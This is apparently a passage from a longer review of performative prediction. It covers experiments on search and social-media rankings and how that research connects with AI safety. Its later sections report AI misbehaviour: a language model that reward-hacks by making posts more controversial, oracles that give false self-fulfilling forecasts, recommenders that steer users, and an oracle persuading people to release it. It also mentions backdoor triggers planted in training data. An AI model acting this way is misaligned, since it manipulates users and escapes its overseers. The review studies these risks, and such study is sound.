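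A firm's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering its users. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, any model's loss after deployment differs from its loss on current data by at most LP. The model that fits current data best can do at most LP worse after deployment, and the performatively optimal model can do at most LP better, so the second can beat the first by at most 2LP. A firm with almost no power over its users therefore has almost nothing to gain by steering them, while a firm with great power may have a lot to gain, though measuring its power doesn't show whether it is trying to steer them.

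In a theoretical model based on strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most power and that personalized decisions increase a firm's power. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because users can switch between them.

P is the largest average change that any algorithm a firm could deploy would cause. Nobody outside the firm can try them all, but the average effect of switching to any one of them is a lower bound on P. The same search can't happen under two rankings at once, so an experimenter needs to assign rankings to searches at random. The difference between the two groups' average results then estimates the effect.

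Comparing averages can also understate how much behavior changes, because opposite reactions cancel. Suppose a new ranking makes 25 users in 100 stop clicking a link and another 5 start. The click rate falls by 20 percentage points, although 30 in 100 users changed what they did.

The bound also requires that one user's ranking doesn't affect another user's behaviour. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, performative power concerns an action the firm applies to everyone at once, while an experiment usually estimates the effect on people one at a time. The assumption is reasonable for web searches but doubtful for social media, where people read and answer one another's posts.

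Hardt and colleagues first applied the method to an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, so the lower bound on performative power is 0.0048. This effect is small in absolute terms, but it is a 21% increase over the second slot's click rate of about 0.023.

### Moving a search result down the page

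A European antitrust case prompted a larger test. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. How much traffic such changes can redirect depends on Google's performative power, which Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) set out to measure without the company's help in *An engine not a camera*.

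The researchers recruited 85 people who installed a browser extension and went on searching as usual. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements and shopping boxes, or combine these changes. It took about 40 milliseconds and finished before the page became visible, and early testers gave no sign of noticing. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Over five months the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

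Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it received 24%, a drop of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 points, so Google's performative power is at least 0.27 for this outcome and these users.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that every ranking they tested was therefore close to performatively stable. If a search engine ordered results by clicks, the clicks would confirm its existing order, even if it had started with a worse one. Google's original order was still better in one respect, because its first result drew more clicks in the top position than other results did when moved there. Ordinary click records reflect both relevance and position, so separating the two required an experiment.

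The researchers also looked at searches where Google displayed a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the recorded events. The table shows what share of its clicks the first result lost under each combination of changes.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
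| Add the box and advertisements and move the result down one place | 66% |

The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding boxes and advertisements by comparing ordinary pages with pages where the extension had hidden them. The often-quoted 66% therefore reflects the combined effect of several changes on a small minority of searches, though these searches were the ones that mattered in the shopping case.

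To turn this into an effect on a whole website, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work through an example. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. The loss in first place can be as large as 66%. They assume that it is a fifth smaller in second place and, to be cautious, use the smaller figure for both. The share of the site's traffic that Google could redirect is then

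0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

The Commission's decision supports the first of these numbers, reporting that Google supplied up to 82% of traffic to such sites, but the 70% and the reduction for second place are assumptions. If Google moved the site down only one place, the 66% would become 44% and the result would fall to about 20%. If the site were also in the top two for only 35% of its visits from Google, the result would be about 10%, which could still be a serious loss to a small business.

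The researchers contacted participants personally or by email, so the sample doesn't represent all Google users. However, the Commission's decision reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places. The results for Bing suggest an even larger effect but are based on only about 600 searches.

This experiment measures clicks and can't detect a change in lasting preferences. Its analysis assumes that altering one search doesn't affect what the person does in later ones. If users had slowly come to trust or prefer different websites, that would have violated the assumption without showing up in the findings. The researchers kept the alterations small to make the assumption plausible. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation made larger changes and had to stop after a week because the search results became noticeably worse.

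### What an engagement ranking selects

A platform's effect on attitudes depends first on what its ranking shows people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter (now X). Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a post, for instance by replying, sharing it or spending two minutes on it.

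For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the posts in random order. Unlike earlier studies of popular posts, this comparison allows for the fact that some people choose to follow angry accounts.

The posts selected by the ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones (a standard deviation measures how much ratings ordinarily vary), and for political posts the difference was 0.75. The selected posts also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. After reading them, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about those opponents and slightly better about their own side.

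Users rated the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than the most recent posts, but they valued the political posts it chose less than recent political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it, so a company that judged the ranking by time spent would have kept it.

Milli and colleagues also reordered the collected posts by how much each user said they valued them. The reordered feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer posts from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. Still, the test is a practical example of the difficulty Carroll and colleagues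 found in choosing which preferences a system should serve.

The audit links engagement, a known training target, to the content that a deployed system selected. But it measured feelings immediately after each post, and didn't test whether they lasted until the next day or whether the ranking had learned to cause them.

The comparison with recent posts may also understate the ranking's influence. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and writers may learn to post what it promotes, so the ranking already influences some of what appears in the chronological feed. Strategic classification would predict that writers adapt in this way. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand readers can't measure this adaptation, because it gives writers almost no reason to change what they post.

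### Changing people's feeds for days or weeks

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) was the largest early test of whether effects last. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But after three months, their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the ranked feed.

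Other experiments in the same collaboration had similar results. Showing people less content from those who agreed with them, or fewer reshared posts, did not change their political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

An experiment on X suggests why switching a ranking off may reveal little. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with keeping the same feed.

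| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans emphasize | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The second comparison had about three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index by only 0.02, which could easily be chance.

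Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative ones. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, people assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. People who were already using the ranked feed kept following the same accounts when they left it.

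Guess and colleagues' experiment shows that three months without the ranking didn't change attitudes. It can't rule out that years with the ranking had an effect, because in a population with memory, the kind that Brown and colleagues modeled, removing a ranking doesn't return the population to its earlier state.

The asymmetry has another possible explanation. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users of the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such measured differences, but these users may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how they react to unfamiliar views. Many had presumably also seen the algorithmic feed before rejecting it, so the experiment may not have measured the effect of first exposure.

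Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The shift in opinions seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Feelings about the parties can change when an experiment targets particular posts more directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the feed.

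After three days without changes, a browser extension moved the flagged posts far down some people's feeds for a week, which cut exposure to those posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

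People who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more became 2.5 points colder. Most participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Both estimates are quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.2 to 4.1 points for the first and 0.2 to 4.8 for the second.

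Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the rise in hostility between American partisans. This comparison describes the size of the effect. The study can't show whether the effect would last three years, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but were no longer significant in that survey.

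### Influence and optimization

These experiments show that rankings can influence clicks, followed accounts, short-term feelings and some political opinions. None of them shows that a platform's system learned to choose content because of its later effect on users. In the search experiment and in Piccardi and colleagues' study, the researchers chose the rankings themselves, so the results don't show what any company's training rewarded.

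Gauthier and colleagues studied X's ranking as the company had built it. The posts it showed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, and it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones. Conservative posts may have attracted more engagement at the time, or the company may have preferred them for other reasons. Changing people's opinions may also have made them more active later, and the system may have learned to exploit this. The system would be steering users' opinions to improve its score only in this last case. An earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform, so his preferences are unlikely to be the full explanation.

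Piccardi and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that steering people towards hostility would increase engagement. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones received no more than other political posts. Seeing more or fewer flagged posts didn't significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they shared and liked posts. The rates of sharing and liking did move in the expected direction, so a larger experiment might find a small gain in engagement. On this evidence, training a ranking on engagement would clearly favour political posts, but it's unclear whether it would also favour making people dislike their opponents.

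An incentive to steer users can still arise when platforms try several rankings on live users and keep the one that best brings people back. This selection works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A company could test for this on a real platform by training two rankings on the same immediate clicks, also rewarding one of them for users' later behaviour, and comparing what they recommend. This would be a practical version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, and it needs access that none of these researchers had.

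### Predictions that are meant to fail

In public services, by contrast, a school or hospital often predicts an outcome in order to prevent it. Wisconsin's dropout scores failed by that standard, because they predicted dropout well but had no effect on it.

Accuracy is a poor measure of success when predictions are used to decide who gets help. Suppose a school estimates that each of 100 students has a 40% risk of dropping out, and offers them all help. If the help prevents half of the expected dropouts, 20 students leave and the estimates look far too high. If the help does nothing, 40 leave and the estimates look perfect, so judging by accuracy alone would favour the programme that failed.

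*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, describes a more dangerous case in hospitals. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the death then counts as a correct prediction. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital can have the opposite effect, because staff may give those patients extra care that keeps them from returning. A model can therefore be highly accurate whether its predictions had no effect or caused the harm they forecast.

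A service could tell these cases apart by withholding some scores at random, or by comparing people just above and just below the score at which staff intervene. The Wisconsin result also shows that a prediction about people isn't performative to any important degree unless somebody acts on it and the action works.

### Why outsiders can seldom estimate a distribution map

The theorems on retraining use the distribution map, which gives the data that would result from each possible model. An experiment usually compares only two or three models, so even a perfect one measures just a few points on the map, and the theorems also depend on the rest of it.

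The problem is clearest for sensitivity, the largest amount the data can move per unit of change in the model. If an experimenter compares two models one unit apart and the data move by 0.3, the sensitivity is at least 0.3, but another pair one unit apart might move the data by 2. An experiment can therefore show that the condition in Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem fails, but no finite number of comparisons can show that it holds without further assumptions about how people respond. Similarly, an experiment that finds a large effect proves that a firm has performative power, but researchers may find a small effect only because they tried the wrong change.

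Outsiders face further obstacles:

- They can reorder what appears on a screen, but they don't know the platform's model or which change to its parameters would produce the new order.
- A browser extension can work only with posts that the platform has already delivered. To add flagged posts to people's feeds, Piccardi and colleagues had to borrow them from other participants' feeds.
- The platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone, as Gauthier and colleagues point out.
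- Most of what outsiders know about whether participants stuck to their assigned feed comes from the participants. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 85% said they had mostly or always done so.
- The effects may depend on how long people used earlier versions, which nobody outside the company can reconstruct.

A company can overcome some of these problems because it knows its model and can test changes on millions of people. But an ordinary trial gives the new ranking to only some users, while the rest keep writing posts for the old one. The trial therefore doesn't directly measure the distribution map, which describes what would happen if everyone had the new ranking permanently.

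### Detecting performative drift

A developer who can't estimate the whole map might still want to know whether the model is affecting the data at all. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes, called performative drift, from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. Standard monitoring tools raise an alarm when the data change but don't distinguish between the two kinds of change.

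Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a method based on deliberate interference. It has three steps:

1. Divide the range of one feature into bands and assign predictions by band, regardless of what the model would say. Neighbouring bands get opposite predictions, like the squares of a checkerboard.
2. After a fixed number of cases, swap the predictions, and continue swapping them at regular intervals.
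3. For each interval, measure whether cases of a given kind became more or less common. Then use a statistical test to compare intervals in which those cases received the correct prediction with intervals in which they received the wrong one.

Suppose a video site uses predictions to choose which kinds of video to promote, and promoting a kind leads people to make more of it. Each kind should then become more common while the site promotes it and less common when the predictions are swapped. There is no reason to expect a change with an outside cause, such as a holiday, to follow the timing of the swaps.

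On artificial data, the method could detect weaker effects when the intervals were longer, because feedback had more time to build up. It also worked on three datasets to which the researchers had added performative drift. Without performative drift, it raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. The researchers had set the test's threshold at 1%, so a positive result can be much less certain than a 1% threshold would imply.

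The method's main drawback is that it gives some people arbitrary predictions. This might be tolerable for video recommendations but not for loans or medical treatment. A developer can apply the checkerboard to only a fraction of cases and use the normal model for the rest, but Gower-Winter and colleagues found that detection becomes less reliable as that fraction shrinks. Only someone who controls the predictions can use the method, which rules out most independent researchers.

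Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no existing dataset in which anyone had detected performative drift, so the method has not yet been shown to work on feedback that arose naturally. It may also miss influence that persists, because it tests for changes that reverse when the predictions change back. The people who followed new accounts on X, for example, kept following them after the algorithm was gone.

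## How far these researchers have engaged with AI safety

An antitrust case prompted the experiment on Google's search results, and the Wisconsin study was about students at risk of dropping out. Neither was about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. But both deal with predictions that change people, which is also the worry behind research on oracle AI and manipulative recommenders. Publications are partial evidence of whether researchers in these areas know one another's work.

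Surveys are a good place to start, because their authors decide which neighbouring subjects readers should know about. Four recent surveys cover performative prediction or strategic classification, and each can be checked for whether it discusses alignment, oracle AI or manipulation by AI systems, and how accurately. The evidence that safety researchers have engaged with this field is in their citations, terminology and acknowledgements.

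### What the surveys mention

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a section with reward hacking in its heading, but most of it is about fairness. They explain, for example, that a default harms the borrower as well as the lender, so a lending rule designed to treat groups equally may not help a disadvantaged group in the long run. The section has one sentence on reward hacking, in which they cite a 2024 paper by Alexander Pan and colleagues and say that performativity can encourage generative models to hack their reward, with harmful side effects that accuracy tests don't reveal.

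Another passage, on methods that search for a performatively optimal model by deploying one model after another, bears on safety without mentioning alignment. Suppose the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, and the distribution map has sensitivity ε. A candidate's loss after deployment can differ from its loss on current data by at most Lε times its distance from the current model. If a candidate's loss on current data is 0.5 and this bound is 0.1, its loss after deployment will be at least 0.4. A developer whose current model has a loss of 0.3 can rule the candidate out without trying it on anyone.

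This protects people only from models that predict badly, so a model that predicted its users well but harmed them would pass. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest adding constraints to the search to guard against harmful effects and refer readers to research on safe reinforcement learning, but they don't develop the idea further.

The survey ends with the power of platforms and with ways for users to push back. Suppose a share α of a platform's users add the same hidden signal, such as a watermark in a video, to everything they contribute, and give all of it the same label in the training data. Let ξ be the share of other people's data that happens to carry the signal. If the platform fits its data as well as possible, its model will give that label to an item with the signal with probability at least

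1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

With 1% of users taking part and a signal otherwise found in one item in 10,000, this is about 99%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the strategy as a way for gig workers and little-known musicians to improve their position. To show that suitable signals are easy to find, they cite research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in a model's training data. A security researcher could use the same theorem to show how few people it takes to corrupt a model. The mathematics is relevant to AI safety, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner are thinking of people with little power over a large company, and they don't mention alignment or oracle AI in the main text.

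In a chapter on links with other fields, Kehrenberg and colleagues summarize the work of Oesterheld and colleagues on scoring rules and remark that it describes "an oracle-like AI". They put it under the heading of calibration and say that its goal is a loss function that leads to high-scoring fixed points, which makes it sound like an optimization problem. But Oesterheld and colleagues were worried that an oracle can get its best score by publishing a false forecast, as in the bank-run example. Someone who knew their paper only from this summary would miss the connection with dishonest AI.

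If voters react to an election forecast, a forecaster could model their reactions and retrain until the forecast allowed for them. In the same survey's conclusion, Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against this, even if it makes the forecast more accurate, because an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of attempts to manipulate voters. Their advice is meant for human forecasters, but it resembles the safeguard in Scientist AI, where people can inspect how the system chooses among forecasts that would come true.

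Fybish and Susnjak list "AI Governance & Safety" among their keywords. The risks they classify are technical faults, such as overestimating a model's accuracy, and social harms, such as bias and loss of trust. They use "causal alignment" to mean designing a medical model to improve patients' health instead of only predicting it. They also propose a scheme that rates systems by how strongly they change their data and how serious the consequences are. Their nine examples include credit scoring, bail decisions and computer games, but no language model. The scheme's advice would still be sensible for one, because it puts human governance ahead of automatic retraining wherever the consequences are serious, even if the model has little influence on its data.

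They also cite Hudson's work on competing forecasters, but they describe dishonest reporting as a problem that arises only with competition. In Hudson's paper, a single forecaster already has a reason to lie, and competition is the remedy.

Podimata's survey of strategic classification doesn't discuss AI safety, and manipulation in it always means people gaming a classifier. Podimata writes that the field still needs a concrete application for testing its theorems, and suggests recommender systems and health insurance as possibilities. Testing AI systems that game their graders would be another. Some of the theory in the survey is about how much of its rule an institution should reveal, which people who design tests for AI systems also have to decide. An institution may make fewer errors by publishing its rule than by keeping it secret, because it can then predict exactly how people will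 respond.

### The same problem found twice

AI safety researchers found the problem independently. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle in 2017, and in 2019 Armstrong wrote forum posts about self-confirming predictions, which come true because people read them. Also in 2019, Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine that might learn to make its own predictions come true. Perdomo and colleagues released *Performative Prediction* in February 2020, and Krueger and colleagues released their paper on hidden incentives later that year.

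The two groups started from different questions. Perdomo and colleagues took a standard problem in machine learning, a data distribution that keeps shifting, and asked when retraining would settle. Researchers in their field trace its history to Morgenstern and the economists of the 1950s. When Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list the traditions their framework doesn't cover, they include the sociology of financial markets, the philosopher Ian Hacking's work on how classifying people changes them, and a philosophical literature on "reflexive prediction", but not AI safety. Research on oracles began with the question of how to get useful answers from a very intelligent system without letting it act freely.

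Alexander Pan is one documented link between the groups. Treutlein and his co-authors, who were working on oracles, thank him for pointing them to the academic literature. Their 2023 paper with Oesterheld then placed their results within performative prediction. Pan is also the lead author of the paper on reward hacking that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite. By 2025 Hudson was using the term "performative prediction" in the subtitle of a paper about honest forecasters.

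Researchers on both sides have continued to reach similar results. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a 2025 paper by Perdomo makes nearly the same point as Oesterheld and colleagues. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated (events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time) and still have a high performative risk, as with the accurate 60% forecast in the bank-run example.

By 2026, people designing a safe forecaster had to explain what would happen when others acted on its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues argue that current training methods favour outputs that "implicitly steer the world", partly because training on human feedback rewards a model for its effect on the people who judge it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also use "steer" to mean lowering loss by changing the data. In performative prediction terms, Bengio and colleagues' training rules for Scientist AI would stop developers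 from selecting models for performative optimality.

### Papers with authors from both sides

Some researchers had worked with both groups before the citations show much contact between them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, from 2018, includes among its authors Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, who had worked together on how robots should learn what people want, and Moritz Hardt, who had helped found strategic classification. They were concerned about the burden that cautious institutions place on qualified applicants, and Podimata classifies the paper under fairness, so the involvement of alignment researchers doesn't make it a paper about alignment.

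The 2023 audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll, Dragan and others came closer to AI safety. It tested whether ranking posts by engagement gave users what they valued, and alignment researchers ask the same question about any system trained on a stand-in for what people want. However, the harms it examined were anger and political hostility.

Both literatures cite Dylan Hadfield-Menell's work, but for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2020 paper he wrote with Simon Zhuang when explaining why misaligned systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. Podimata cites a 2023 paper, written with Hadfield-Menell and Andreas Haupt, on whether people choose what to click in order to influence later recommendations. In that paper, the users are the strategic ones, and the aim is to design better recommenders.

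*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, 2024) is the joint paper most directly about safety. Meena Jagadeesan had earlier helped develop the measure of performative power. In one of the paper's examples, a language model given the task of increasing engagement on Twitter rereads its earlier posts and makes the new ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

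This example needs no retraining, because the model's parameters stay the same. The feedback passes through the text the model reads before writing the next post. A developer who checked for performative stability by fitting a new model to the latest data could therefore miss this feedback. The paper applied the idea of a feedback loop from prediction to a system that acts, which none of the four surveys does at any length.

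### Why there has been so little contact

Physical distance can't be the main reason, because Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, another founder of performative prediction, both wrote their doctoral theses at Berkeley, where Dragan and Carroll also worked.

Publishing habits explain more of the gap between this research and AI safety. Fybish and Susnjak searched three databases for work on performative prediction and narrowed 724 results to 84. They excluded anything that wasn't scholarly, which ruled out Alignment Forum posts, however relevant. They acknowledge that they may have missed related work that uses other terms. Their survey doesn't cite Krueger and colleagues' paper on "auto-induced distributional shift".

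Search terms don't explain every gap, though. The paper by Oesterheld and colleagues isn't among those references either, although it appeared at an academic conference and has "performative predictions" in its title. It may have been overlooked, or it may have been read and judged to be outside the survey's subject, and the reference list doesn't show which.

A citation also doesn't prove that anyone engaged with an argument, as the accounts of Hudson's and Oesterheld's work show. Conversations usually go unrecorded. If Treutlein and his co-authors hadn't thanked Pan, they would appear to have found the literature by themselves. Other researchers may have learned about the problem through conversations they never mentioned. The documents support only the conclusion that the two groups had some contact, mostly after 2022, and that the main surveys still treat AI safety as marginal.

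### Different harms and different agents

Staying apart may be reasonable if the groups are trying to prevent different harms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss unfair lending, predictive policing and the market power of Google and Amazon. They quote a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that Amazon deliberately steers shoppers away from certain offers. Bengio and colleagues begin with AI systems that protect themselves, seek power or resist being shut down.

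The difference affects which methods make sense. Many algorithms for performative prediction learn how people react by deploying a model and observing the result. That is acceptable if a bad model loses a bank some money or sends drivers down a slow road, but not if one deployment could cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the chance that a model is dangerous before anyone uses it. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risks has good reason to look for methods outside performative prediction.

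But the harms overlap more than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, which can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs, as an example of misalignment today. Like a recommender's effects, this harm can build up over many conversations, and researchers can measure it as it happens. Methods for studying performativity are well suited to it.

A more serious obstacle is that the theories differ about who makes the choices. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a decision problem in which each possible action is to deploy a particular model, so the institution makes the choice. In research on oracles, the forecaster itself chooses what to report. A theorem that identifies the institution's best model therefore doesn't show that a trained system will try to influence people.

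Selection blurs the distinction between institution and system, because it can produce a model that steers without anyone planning it, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The distinction matters most for a capable system that works out for itself how to influence people, because it might do so even if its developers had never selected for that behavior.

### One formula, opposite goals

A third reading is that the two groups are studying the same problem under different names. The mathematics supports this. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an oracle's expected score is its performative risk with the sign reversed, so an oracle that maximizes its score is doing the same thing as a developer who minimizes performative risk. Several other ideas also correspond.

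| Performative prediction | Research on oracles and hidden incentives |
|---|---|
| Distribution shift caused by the model | Auto-induced distributional shift |
| Performatively stable model | Fixed-point prediction |
| Performatively optimal model | Forecast with the highest score, counting its own influence |
| Repeated gradient descent | Training with a stop-gradient |

The correspondence is closest when a system can report any probability. A model with limited capacity may be stable but inaccurate, because no available model fits its data well.

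The groups often want to do different things with the mathematics. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that an institution is usually interested in performative optimality, and they treat stability mainly as an easier substitute. The reasons they give for preferring stability for its own sake are practical: it is easier to check, and ordinary retraining can find it. Safety researchers have a further reason to prefer it, since training that aims at a stable point doesn't reward a system for changing people, whereas searching for the optimum does.

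If a hospital's predictions influence treatment, the hospital should count that effect, and steering can be good when the loss includes patients' health. A safety researcher who read much of the work on performative optimality as a guide to what developers should avoid would therefore be going too far. The dispute is about whether the loss includes everything that matters. It would be easier to settle if each group used the other's results, so the errors in the surveys do more harm than a missing reference usually does.

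### Platform power as safety work

Some would reject the division and say that research on platform power is already safety work, because recommenders are AI systems that influence people on a large scale and their owners profit from the influence. There is also a technical argument, since a firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering people, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain. The limit holds whether an executive ordered the steering, a trial on live users selected it or a model worked it out. A regulator who reduces the firm's power therefore also reduces the reward for manipulation, without having to find out what the model is trying to do, which alignment researchers would like to know but often can't establish.

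This argument is strong for systems that are trying to lower the firm's own loss. It is weaker for a system with another aim, such as avoiding replacement, because influence that served this aim might not affect the loss. Performative power is also an average over all users. If a chatbot changes 2% of its users by 10 units each and the rest not at all, the average change is 0.2. An oracle that persuaded a few people to release it would therefore barely raise its measured performative power.

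The two literatures also give different impressions of competition. In the model of performative power, competition can leave firms with no power over their users, whereas El and Zou's language models mostly became slightly less honest when they competed for an audience. Both findings could hold in the same market. The threat of losing users limits what a firm can impose on them, but the firm may still gain by influencing users in ways they don't notice or object to.

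Fybish and Susnjak summarize a 2023 paper by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi on two attitudes to performative models. Some people welcome the models' effects as a chance to improve outcomes, while others want modellers to predict the effects and correct for them. Khosrowi finds both attitudes unsatisfactory, because modellers who use forecasts to promote their own values may damage the forecasts' credibility, and those who only correct for the effects may give up benefits. In 2025 Khosrowi, Markus Ahlers and Philippe van Basshuysen reviewed the ethical problems of self-fulfilling predictions and called for coordinated research to address them.

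Carroll and colleagues, working on alignment, met the same difficulty when they asked which influences on a person's preferences are legitimate. The philosophers mainly discuss public forecasts and institutional decisions, while the alignment researchers discuss assistants and recommenders. In both settings, somebody has to decide where it is acceptable to steer people, and achieving a lower loss doesn't show that the steering is acceptable.
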